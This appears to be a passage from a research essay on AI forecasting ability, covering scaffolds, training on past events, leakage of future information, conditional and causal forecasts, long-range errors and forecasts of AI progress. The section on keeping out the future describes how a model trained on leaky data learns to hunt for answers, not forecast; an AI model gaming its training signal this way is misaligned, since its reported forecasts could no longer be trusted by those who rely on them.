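Forecasting skill has mostly improved along with AI models' other abilities, but developers can also improve it separately by training a model on past events or building a scaffold around it. By the best estimates, a good scaffold adds as much forecasting skill as six to nine months of ordinary model progress. That is enough to change whether good forecasting arrives before a dangerous capability, if the two would otherwise have arrived close together.

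### Forecasting and general ability

Karger and colleagues (2024) compared the Brier scores of the models they tested with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was −0.68, so models that people preferred tended to make smaller forecasting errors. Brier scores also had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a Brier score about 0.028 lower, slightly more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters at the time.

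These correlations come from few models. The p-value for compute, 0.046, implies a sample of nine or ten models. When Karger and colleagues extended the trend line to estimate how much compute a model would need to match the superforecasters, the top of their 95% interval was nearly 900 times the bottom.

The relationship between general capability and forecasting performance looks weaker among recent models. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 65 bots that mostly differed only in their language model. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the much older o3 scored 8.5, all with wide margins of error. In Metaculus's survey of outside developers, the correlation between a bot's score and the release date of its main model was only 0.14. But most of those developers used recent models that differ little in general ability, so other differences between their bots matter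 more.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the skills are inseparable. Developers have mostly improved models by making them larger and training them on more data, which improves nearly everything at once. Height and vocabulary also rise together in schoolchildren because both increase with age, but a teacher can improve a child's vocabulary without affecting the child's height. Finding out whether forecasting can be separated requires deliberately improving it and measuring what else changes. Chatbot Arena is also a poor measure of danger because it records which answers people like, not whether a model can hack a computer or help someone make a virus.

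At least one part of forecasting, using search to improve accuracy, does not seem to follow general ability closely. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced a test called FABench and used it to compare eight recent models on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Searching for information improved every model, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. The size of the gain had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages the model read per question, but only 0.24 with its accuracy without tools. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate without tools, read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and caught up with the leading group. Eight models is a small sample, and the models that read more may differ in other ways. But a developer can easily make a model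 read more without making it better at biology.

### How models learn from outcomes

Training a model to forecast requires many questions with known answers. FABench is a test, but its method of producing questions would also work for training. An AI agent searches calendars published before a chosen date for statistics due after it. A template turns each one into a question, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The agent also searches old news for one-off events, such as elections and drug approvals. A second agent checks that each question is unambiguous and was still open on the chosen date, and the system records the outcome from a named source. The first 287 questions took some manual work, but an earlier run, for 1 March 2026, had produced another 532.

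Developers can then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, reasoning in writing and ending with a probability. Software scores each attempt against the outcome, without anyone having to judge the reasoning, and adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely. For example, if the model gives an event probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The average is 0.30, so the software reinforces the reasoning behind the last two answers, which have below-average errors.

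If a model gives a high probability to an event that had only a 40% chance, and the event happens, the training software rewards overconfidence. Such mistakes cancel out over thousands of questions, because accurate probabilities have the best average Brier score. But a model probably needs more examples to learn forecasting than to learn coding, since a bad forecast can score well by luck, while a program that passes a good set of tests is usually correct.

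Developers could avoid some of this noise by teaching a model to imitate human forecasters, but that may not make its forecasts more accurate. Metaculus optimised the instructions for a GPT-4.1 bot to bring its forecasts closer to the human crowd's. The new instructions did so, but the bot scored lower with them in the fall 2025 tournament, averaging 2.8 points per question compared with 4.7 with the old ones.

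### Keeping out the future

Training a model to forecast past events works only if the model cannot find out what happened. If the answer leaks, the model earns the highest reward by finding it, so it learns to look for leaks rather than to forecast.

Answers can leak into a forecasting test through the model's own memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper that Metaculus cites, found a 52% gap in Brier score when models only pretended not to know about events, so developers need questions about events after the model's training data ends. Answers can also leak through search. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions in September 2026, then repeated the searches once the answers were known. The later results practically stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions despite date filters, which can miss articles that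 publishers have since updated.

FABench tries to keep a model from seeing information from after the forecast date in two ways. Some of the model's search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before that date. The rest come from the live web, where an AI reviewer that sees neither the question nor the answer blocks pages it judges to contain later information. It blocked 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had the reviewer recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found 14 that it should have blocked.

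Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four layers of filtering, but 1.5% of the search results that got through still contained information from after the forecast date. If such leaks were spread evenly, a system that read 50 results for a question would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. Some of these leaks would be harmless, but training would strongly reward a model for finding the others.

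### What the training experiments found

Two experiments that Metaculus describes produced large gains. In one, the forecasting company Mantic and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. The model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. On yes-or-no questions, this is like raising the probability given to what happened from 65% to 69%. The trained model was about level with Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest general-purpose models of late 2025.

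The other experiment used a method called Future-as-Label to train Foresight-32B, Lightning Rod's 32-billion-parameter model. On Metaculus questions held back from training, the model had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model seven times larger that was given instructions alone. Lightning Rod (2026) reports that Foresight-v3, the version that ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July, runs on a single graphics processor.

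Both Brier and Metaculus scores here come from past questions, where leaks are a risk. Live results for Foresight-32B are mixed. It reached first place on a live sports leaderboard, but in a comparison by Murphy, the forecasts it submitted to ForecastBench in November 2025 scored 5.6 points lower on the Brier Index than those of a new scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro. Foresight-32B also scored 1.5 points lower than a simple rule that repeated market prices and used historical frequencies for everything else, although that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with the scaffold is somewhat unfair to Foresight-32B, because the scaffold used a newer model and made its forecasts after the events, so only the scaffold could have benefited from leaks.

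Training has therefore made small models very good for their size, but Metaculus found no trained open-weight model that beat the best general-purpose models of its time. Training improved gpt-oss-120b by about as much as general-purpose models improve in five months, by Metaculus's measure. That did not put it ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, because it had started well behind. Getting ahead of the best general-purpose models would require similar training on one of the strongest models, and that usually takes the cooperation of the company that owns it. Metaculus lists such training as an open question for research. Torchcast, which led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, but its results do not show how much the training contributed.

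Models trained to forecast also need current information. FABench included two models trained to give calibrated probabilities. They answered without searching and scored about the same as someone who says 50% every time. Models also become less accurate as their training data ages. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

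### Did other skills improve too?

Metaculus and Lightning Rod report only forecasting scores for these models, which do not show whether the training also improved coding, biology or hacking. This would be easy to check by testing a model on those skills before and after training. If its hacking score rose by as much as it would in several months of ordinary progress, the training would do little to put forecasting ahead of dangerous capabilities.

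The best indirect evidence suggests that the gains from forecasting training can be narrow. The small model described earlier learned to compare research ideas in language processing but did badly at comparing them in other fields. Training that does not carry over to the same task in another field seems unlikely to carry over to hacking.

How much forecasting training improves other capabilities probably depends on the method, however. Training a model to turn a prepared news summary into a probability teaches it little else, but training it to carry out long searches, notice what is missing and try again builds skills that would also help it break into a computer. Methods that help a model learn from less data, which worried Wei Dai, would probably improve other capabilities even more.

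### What scaffolds add

A scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so spillover is less of a concern. Its value is also easier to measure, because the same model can forecast with and without it. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot with the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. General-purpose models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress. The full range of 5 to 11 points corresponds to about six to twelve months.

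The estimate is probably a little high for a typical good scaffold, because Metaculus picked the five best bots after seeing the results, and some of their success was luck. But the simple bot already searched for news and combined five forecasts, so the total gain over a bare model would have been larger.

The simple bots have since fallen in the rankings. Metaculus's best simple bot came second in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that fall and 18th in spring 2026. Metaculus concluded from its fall survey that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. But the spring ranking exaggerates the effect of scaffolding. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while nine of the ten highest-placed developers in its survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in Metaculus's best bots.

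Alexander gave no calculation for his November 2026 estimate of about six months. He had used the nine-month figure in July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but noted that the figure was already about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. The drop from nine to six is therefore weak evidence that the gap is closing. Metaculus's own figures could support a larger gap. The best general-purpose model trailed the Pros by about 16 points in May, while the top bot in Metaculus's spring tournament trailed them by only 4.5. That difference would correspond to a gap of about a year, though the two comparisons used different questions and methods.

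Murphy's experiments show how much the value of a scaffold depends on the model inside it. After every search, the scaffold made the model update a structured note containing its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The note raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the Brier Index by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. At the rate the Forecasting Research Institute measured in October 2025, these gains equal about nine months and just under six months of progress, respectively. The note made GPT-5.4's forecasts slightly worse, though the change was not statistically significant. A developer who had built the note for Gemini and then switched to GPT-5.4 would have lost all of that gain.

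Nobody has established which parts of a scaffold help in general. Metaculus compared 33 features of bots and their development with the bots' spring scores, and none had a statistically significant link after correcting for the number of comparisons. Among the fall prize winners, a bot's score had a correlation of 0.48 with capping extreme probabilities and 0.38 with working out how often similar events had happened, but both correlations were close to zero across the spring bots.

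Better search is still a promising way to improve forecasts. Tao and colleagues gave models the recorded results of four search services and found that switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. Where a model was furthest behind the market, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the information it had. However, Metaculus compared search services over three seasons and found none that was consistently better than the others. A developer can probably gain more by combining several services than by looking for the best one.

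### Extra reasoning effort

Developers can also have a model reason for longer before it answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots in which one bot had a higher reasoning setting than the other, and the bot with the higher setting won in every pair. If the setting made no difference, the chance of eight wins would be 1 in 256. The pairs all answered the same questions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

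GPT-5.1 improved most among the pairs with published scores, from 4.6 to 11.3. At 0.9 points a month, that gain equals more than seven months of progress. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained only 2.7 points and GPT-5.2 only 2.2, equal to two to three months.

Reasoning for longer improves a model's mathematics, coding and presumably hacking as well as its forecasting, so it does not in itself favour forecasting. It helps forecasting mature before dangerous capabilities only if people who want good forecasts spend more on longer reasoning than attackers do.

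### From points to months of lead time

Dividing the gain by the speed of general progress gives the head start:

head start in months = gain in points ÷ general-purpose models' progress in points per month

Suppose general-purpose models will forecast well enough for a health ministry's purposes in a year, and six months later will be able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Without special work on forecasting, the lead time is six months. A scaffold that adds 8 points would give the ministry equally good forecasts about nine months earlier, increasing the lead time to about 15 months. Subtracting the 14 months from the earlier example (eight for the ministry to prepare and six for its safeguard to take effect) leaves a useful lead time of about one month.

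| Situation | Head start | Months from good general-purpose forecasting to danger | Lead time | Useful lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 0 | 6 | 6 | −8 |
| Scaffold adds 8 points | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Scaffold adds 5.4 points | 6 | 6 | 12 | −2 |
| Scaffold adds 8 points, all AI progress 50% faster | 6 | 4 | 10 | −4 |
| Scaffold adds 8 points, attackers' scaffolds also worth nine months | 9 | −3 | 6 | −8 |

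Whether the safeguard takes effect before or after the pathogen becomes possible depends on whether Metaculus's estimate of nine months or Alexander's of six is right. In this example, faster progress is worse than a weaker scaffold because it shortens both the head start and the time until the danger, while the ministry still needs 14 months. If scaffolds help attackers as much as they help forecasters, the head start disappears.

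The lead that scaffolds give would also nearly disappear if general-purpose models did what scaffolds do now. If ChatGPT searched widely and combined several forecasts on its own, a scaffold might add only one more point, or about a month's lead. This may happen soon for ordinary questions about the next few months, if Alexander is right about how fast general-purpose models are catching up.

But the ministry might be able to start earlier, because a forecaster can be useful before it is as good as the people it advises. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined forecasts from four open-weight models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 past questions. After calibration, even the best model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

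The combination works by moving the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

The best value of λ, the weight on the model's forecast, depends on how often the model has differed from the market in the right direction. If the market's forecast is 70%, the model's is 55% and λ is 0.25, the combined forecast is about 66%. A model that is often wrong can still help if its forecasts tend to be lower than the market's when the market's are too high. If its differences from the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the best λ is zero.

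The gain was small, and it was measured on questions that had already been answered. But the corrections were larger where markets were thin or crowds were small, and a ministry's specialised questions may have no market. The benefit fell by about half when the models saw the existing forecast first, so the ministry should ask the AI for its estimate before showing it the ministry's own.

### Which gains will last?

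Finnveden, in Forethought's essay on AI for epistemics, gives two tests for whether work on forecasting will still matter in a few years. The problem must be one that more computing power won't soon solve and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to work on. The first test comes from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human know-how.

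Most parts of a scaffold look weak on the first test. Murphy's structured note did not improve GPT-5.4's forecasts. Platt scaling corrects a bot's probabilities using its past errors, for instance by raising 80% to 85% if events it called 80% likely happened 85% of the time. It improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots from early 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, but Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scaffolds as a group have held up better than their parts. Developers keep replacing parts that no longer work, and they may be able to keep a head start of several months, but only if they continue to do so.

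Training on automatically generated questions passes the first test easily, because more computing power means more questions. Finnveden included it among his favourite projects in 2024, although he worried that models were not yet good enough to write and resolve the questions. FABench suggests that they are now nearly good enough. But the work no longer does well on the second test, because Mantic, Lightning Rod and Torchcast all train forecasting models, and xAI and Google DeepMind compete on ForecastBench. Extra money would probably do very little to speed up progress in forecasting the questions that traders also care about.

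Records of what people could have known at a particular time may be the best investment by both tests. ForecastGym's first batch contains 131,000 search results, collected while the questions were open. No amount of computing power can recover what a search engine would have returned in September 2026 if nobody saved it. Forecasting companies have reason to keep such records but less reason to share them. Finnveden also suggests training models on text in chronological order, so that researchers could test an early version on later events. An AI company would have to decide to do this before starting a large training run, and smaller trials would first have to show that it did not make the model worse.

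### Data, computing power and adoption

Forethought expects that outsiders can speed up commercially attractive applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. Besides scaffolds, it recommends working on data, the allocation of computing power and early adoption.

Data on things the market neglects offers the clearest chance to improve forecasting without also improving other capabilities. For example, none of the benchmarks Metaculus reviewed tests forecasts about an organisation's own affairs using its private documents. To build such data, a health ministry could start keeping dated records of its forecasts, the evidence behind them and the results. Forethought similarly suggests collecting examples of known errors to train systems that help people avoid big mistakes.

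Computing power is less of an obstacle for a single ministry. The best bots in fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, so a thousand forecasts would have cost about $1,400. AI companies will make the larger decisions as they automate more of their research, choosing how much of it goes into better forecasting and how much into generally more capable models. Forethought therefore advises winning over the decision-makers in advance.

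Early adoption may help more than either. The ministry could test a scaffold now with an existing model, train its staff to use it and agree on what they will do if a forecast passes some threshold. When a better model came out, the ministry would have to repeat only part of this work. If this cut the eight months of preparation to three, the useful lead time with Alexander's six-month head start would rise from minus two months to plus three. The ministry would gain five months this way, compared with three from a scaffold worth nine months instead of six.

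## Tests on policy questions, long horizons and AI progress

The live forecasting contests mostly asked whether something would happen within a few months. Decisions about dangerous capabilities depend more on what would happen if a ministry acted, what the world will be like in several years, and how quickly AI will improve. AI forecasters have roughly matched top humans on ordinary questions, but there is much less evidence about these harder ones, and most of it is less encouraging.

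### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of event Y if event X happens, written P(Y | X), while a causal forecast gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). The two can differ when something else influences both X and Y.

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether tighter controls on DNA synthesis would make a biological attack less likely next year. There is a 20% chance that the year will be threatening, with a terrorist group trying to obtain a pathogen, and an 80% chance that it will be calm. The ministry has an 80% chance of tightening the controls in a threatening year and a 10% chance in a calm one. Tighter controls halve the risk of an attack in both kinds of year.

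| Chance of an attack | With tighter controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| In a threatening year | 10% | 20% |
| In a calm year | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional forecast | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Causal forecast | 2.8% | 5.6% |

The ministry mostly tightens controls when there is a threat, so two-thirds of the years with tighter controls are threatening, compared with one in 19 of the other years. An official who took the conditional forecasts as advice would conclude that tighter controls more than double the risk. The causal forecasts use the same mix of threatening and calm years in both columns and correctly show that tighter controls halve the risk. The conditional forecasts are still perfectly accurate, so a forecaster who gave them would score well.

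Alexander uses an election to illustrate the same problem. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after they take office, so a Democratic win could be correlated with a bad economy without causing it.

One remedy is to add the common cause to the question. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a system could forecast every combination of the relevant factors, then compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI. The method fails if the system leaves out an important common cause. If ministers tighten the controls because of secret intelligence, a system without access to it could still give the wrong advice. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast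 Conditional Scenarios* directs users to a separate tool when they control the condition themselves, because the question is then causal.

AI systems have had trouble even with plain conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. He gives no scores, but says the systems did not seem to understand the concept entirely. This fits the models' weakness on ForecastBench's 2024 questions about pairs of events, because a forecaster needs the probability of both events to work out a conditional one:

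P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X)

The experts expect AI to improve at this gradually rather than suddenly. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expect a better answer from a new benchmark within a few months.

Progress is hard to measure because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If a condition has a 5% chance, about 95 of every 100 such forecasts will never be scored. Causal forecasts are even harder to score because nobody can observe what would have happened under the rejected option. According to *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), researchers have therefore tested such forecasts only on artificial data or on conditions that occurred.

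### Causal questions in a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure causal forecasting in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can save a game, change one thing and let it continue, then compare the outcome with that of the original game.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) reports a pilot of this method. The researchers stopped games between computer players at turn 60 and gave language models a written report on each civilisation. The models forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. In some copies of the saved game, the researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

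All nine models forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change. Their average error fell by 0.029 to 0.057 when the change was a new government and by 0.013 to 0.062 when it was extra gold. These gains are modest, and the gold is an easy case because it obviously makes the treasury larger.

Lee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, to check that the models were not just reacting to the word "if". Its Brier score stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition, but they do not make clear whether they scored its forecasts against the original game or the altered one. If it was the altered one, Opus 4.5 did much worse than it would have by answering 50% every time, even though it had been told about the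 change.

The pilot does not show how much harder causal forecasting is than conditional forecasting. To compare them, the institute also needs conditional questions about events that arise naturally across many games, and its first release does not include any. The pilot also lacks a good human standard, because the combined forecasts of the ten volunteers who tried 24 of the questions were only about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. The computer players also follow fixed rules, so success in the game would be weak evidence that a system could predict how a rival government will respond to a treaty proposal.

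### Forecasts that contradict each other

A ministry needs its forecasts to be consistent. In the controls example, the overall chance of an attack has to be 3.9%, the average of the two conditional forecasts weighted by how likely the ministry is to tighten the controls. If a system gave 8%, the ministry would know that at least one of the forecasts was wrong, but not which one.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested models for such contradictions. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, someone can sell it both bets for $1.10 and pay out only $1. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about events generated from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. The models were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events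 had richer logical links. Irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse. The method works without knowing the outcomes, so researchers could apply it today to forecasts for 2040.

It may be possible to fix many of these contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, which could search for news, answer groups of related questions. Another model had written each group by adding several questions to an original one. For example, a question about whether a candidate will win by at least 5% might lead to one about winning by at least 1%, which cannot be less likely. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task then read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and revised each group of forecasts together.

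On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the full method cut three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6% and left much more inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, the small model improved accuracy by only 2.7%.

Making forecasts consistent is easy if accuracy doesn't matter, since a system that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance never contradicts itself on them. Yuan and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities just enough to remove every contradiction, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Their full method handles three kinds of relationship: an event and its opposite, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and events that imply one another. It does not check conditional forecasts against overall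 ones, the check the ministry would need most.

### Why long-range skill is hard to train or score

Forecasters learn by making predictions and finding out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets very few chances to do this in a career. A developer who trains a model on real outcomes has the same problem, as Finnveden's account of time horizons suggests.

Forecasters who practice on short-range questions could even learn the wrong lesson. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argues that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but perhaps a bad one for the next decade. He uses a rare catastrophe to show how scoring can hide the mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is a 67% chance that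 no pandemic will happen in the next 20 years, in which case the forecaster who said 0% will have the better record. Even over 50 years with exactly one pandemic, their average Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.0196 for the first forecaster and 0.0200 for the second (lower is better).

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a ministry hears that an attack is likely and prevents it, the forecast looks wrong. Asking what would happen if the ministry did nothing avoids this problem, but nobody can score the answer if the ministry acts. And some questions resolve too late to be useful, such as whether AI will permanently take power away from people.

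Human forecasters' long-range record is short and mixed. Tetlock found in his early research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Sempere contrasts this with *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. That is a good score, but forecasting no change would probably also score well on slow-moving variables. AI systems have hardly any long-range record. ForecastBench includes some long-range questions, but Good Judgment noted in spring 2026 that most of the questions with known answers were short-range.

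The Freeciv games help somewhat, because a researcher can run 210 turns without waiting years. The nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210, where always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so they seem to have failed at forecasting rather than at understanding the position. Lee and colleagues also compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions, and found a correlation of 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.17 at 150 and 0.48 at 210. Models that were better at short-range real-world questions therefore tended to be better at forecasting the game's near future, but less reliably its distant future.

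A ministry could also look for early signs of a threat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, experts build simple networks of linked questions to find the ones most informative about AI risk. If an amateur's success with a harmless virus next year would greatly raise the estimated chance of an attack by 2035, the ministry should forecast that success first and watch for it. It could then score this forecast well before 2035, though the link between the two events would still rest on the experts' judgment.

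### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable models can be worse at some long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 models for ranges instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, a model had to estimate the number of measles cases that had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. Merrill and colleagues scored the whole range, which is like averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold.

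One test used weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models were given 12 weeks of an outbreak's early growth and forecast the rest. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but worse forecasts twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models were better at detecting rapid growth, but they raised their upper estimates too far, and most outbreaks peaked well below those estimates.

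Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in the Freeciv games, simulated epidemics, COVID-19, American house prices after 2005 and hyperinflation. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, the more capable models did better, even if the growth suddenly stopped. In one case of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end it but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

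Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. A model that forecasts with certainty that there will be more than 1,000 cases gets the same Brier score whether its upper estimate is 5,000 or five million. That difference would matter greatly to a ministry deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. The more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, so most existing benchmarks would miss the problem.

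The results may exaggerate the danger for a ministry, which would normally tell the model what the numbers were. Merrill and colleagues mostly gave the models unlabelled figures. Naming the country and the start of the outbreak turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, and telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues also picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had stopped, so these cases do not show how often a model would make this mistake in practice. The measles data avoid that problem because they cover every outbreak season with enough records.

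### Models that know only the past

Training models only on old text, as Finnveden suggests, would let researchers test long-range forecasting skill much faster. A model trained on nothing written after 1990 could make forecasts for the year 2000, and researchers could score them the same day. They could ask it hundreds of questions, try different ways of reasoning, and see whether those that work over six months also work over ten years. They could also train separate models on text up to 1950, 1970 and 1990 to check whether a method works in more than one period.

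Such experiments would be especially useful for forecasting technology. A model trained only on text up to 2015 could forecast the state of AI in 2025. If its forecasts were too low, and models trained on text up to other dates also forecast too little progress in aviation or computers, this would suggest a general tendency to underestimate new technology. If the models' forecasts for most other technologies were accurate, the problem would be more specific to AI.

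The results would be hard to interpret, however. A model might forecast poorly because it had too little text to learn from, rather than because the future was unpredictable. Question writers also know what happened, so they are more likely to ask about the internet than about technologies that failed. Good results would be fairly strong evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but bad results would show much less.

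Researchers can also disguise past events instead of restricting the model. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces all the names in real events and shifts the dates, then has models forecast the probability and timing of what came next. This works with the newest models, but they might still recognise a famous crisis from its details. The benchmark's timing score covers only the 90 days after the forecast, so it tests a different kind of question rather than a longer horizon.

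### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a particularly poor record on AI itself. Nearly every group that Todd scored in October 2026 had underestimated AI progress. AI company leaders were the exception, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Some of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an expert panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. In a later survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters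 Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians for experts and superforecasters.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
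| Todd, 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| LEAP groups, spring 2026 | METR's 80% task length | 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

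Todd's two benchmark forecasts were well above average for the panel, so most members missed by even more. He attributes his early errors to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also overlooked that progress on these benchmarks is steadier on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size as one from 2% to 4%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

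The most striking miss was in mathematics. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that AI-assisted work has now solved several of the problems.

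Forecasts over longer periods had been just as low. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert gave 20% by 2030, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and 60% by 2040, even for AI that only provided substantial help. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could resolve long after the AI finds the solution.

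Experts and superforecasters had made similar errors before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, the institute's later summary of 38 questions, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and that both underestimated AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* says that, on four benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI reached, while experts gave 24.6%. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* pointed out that a separate survey of AI researchers in 2022 had put several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT reached them within months.

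Some forecasts were about right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a benchmark of AI research tasks and fairly close for two others. Todd's panel forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than these forecasters expected a year earlier, so forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. Most people also correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on total economic output and employment by now.

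### What LEAP predicted about AI forecasters

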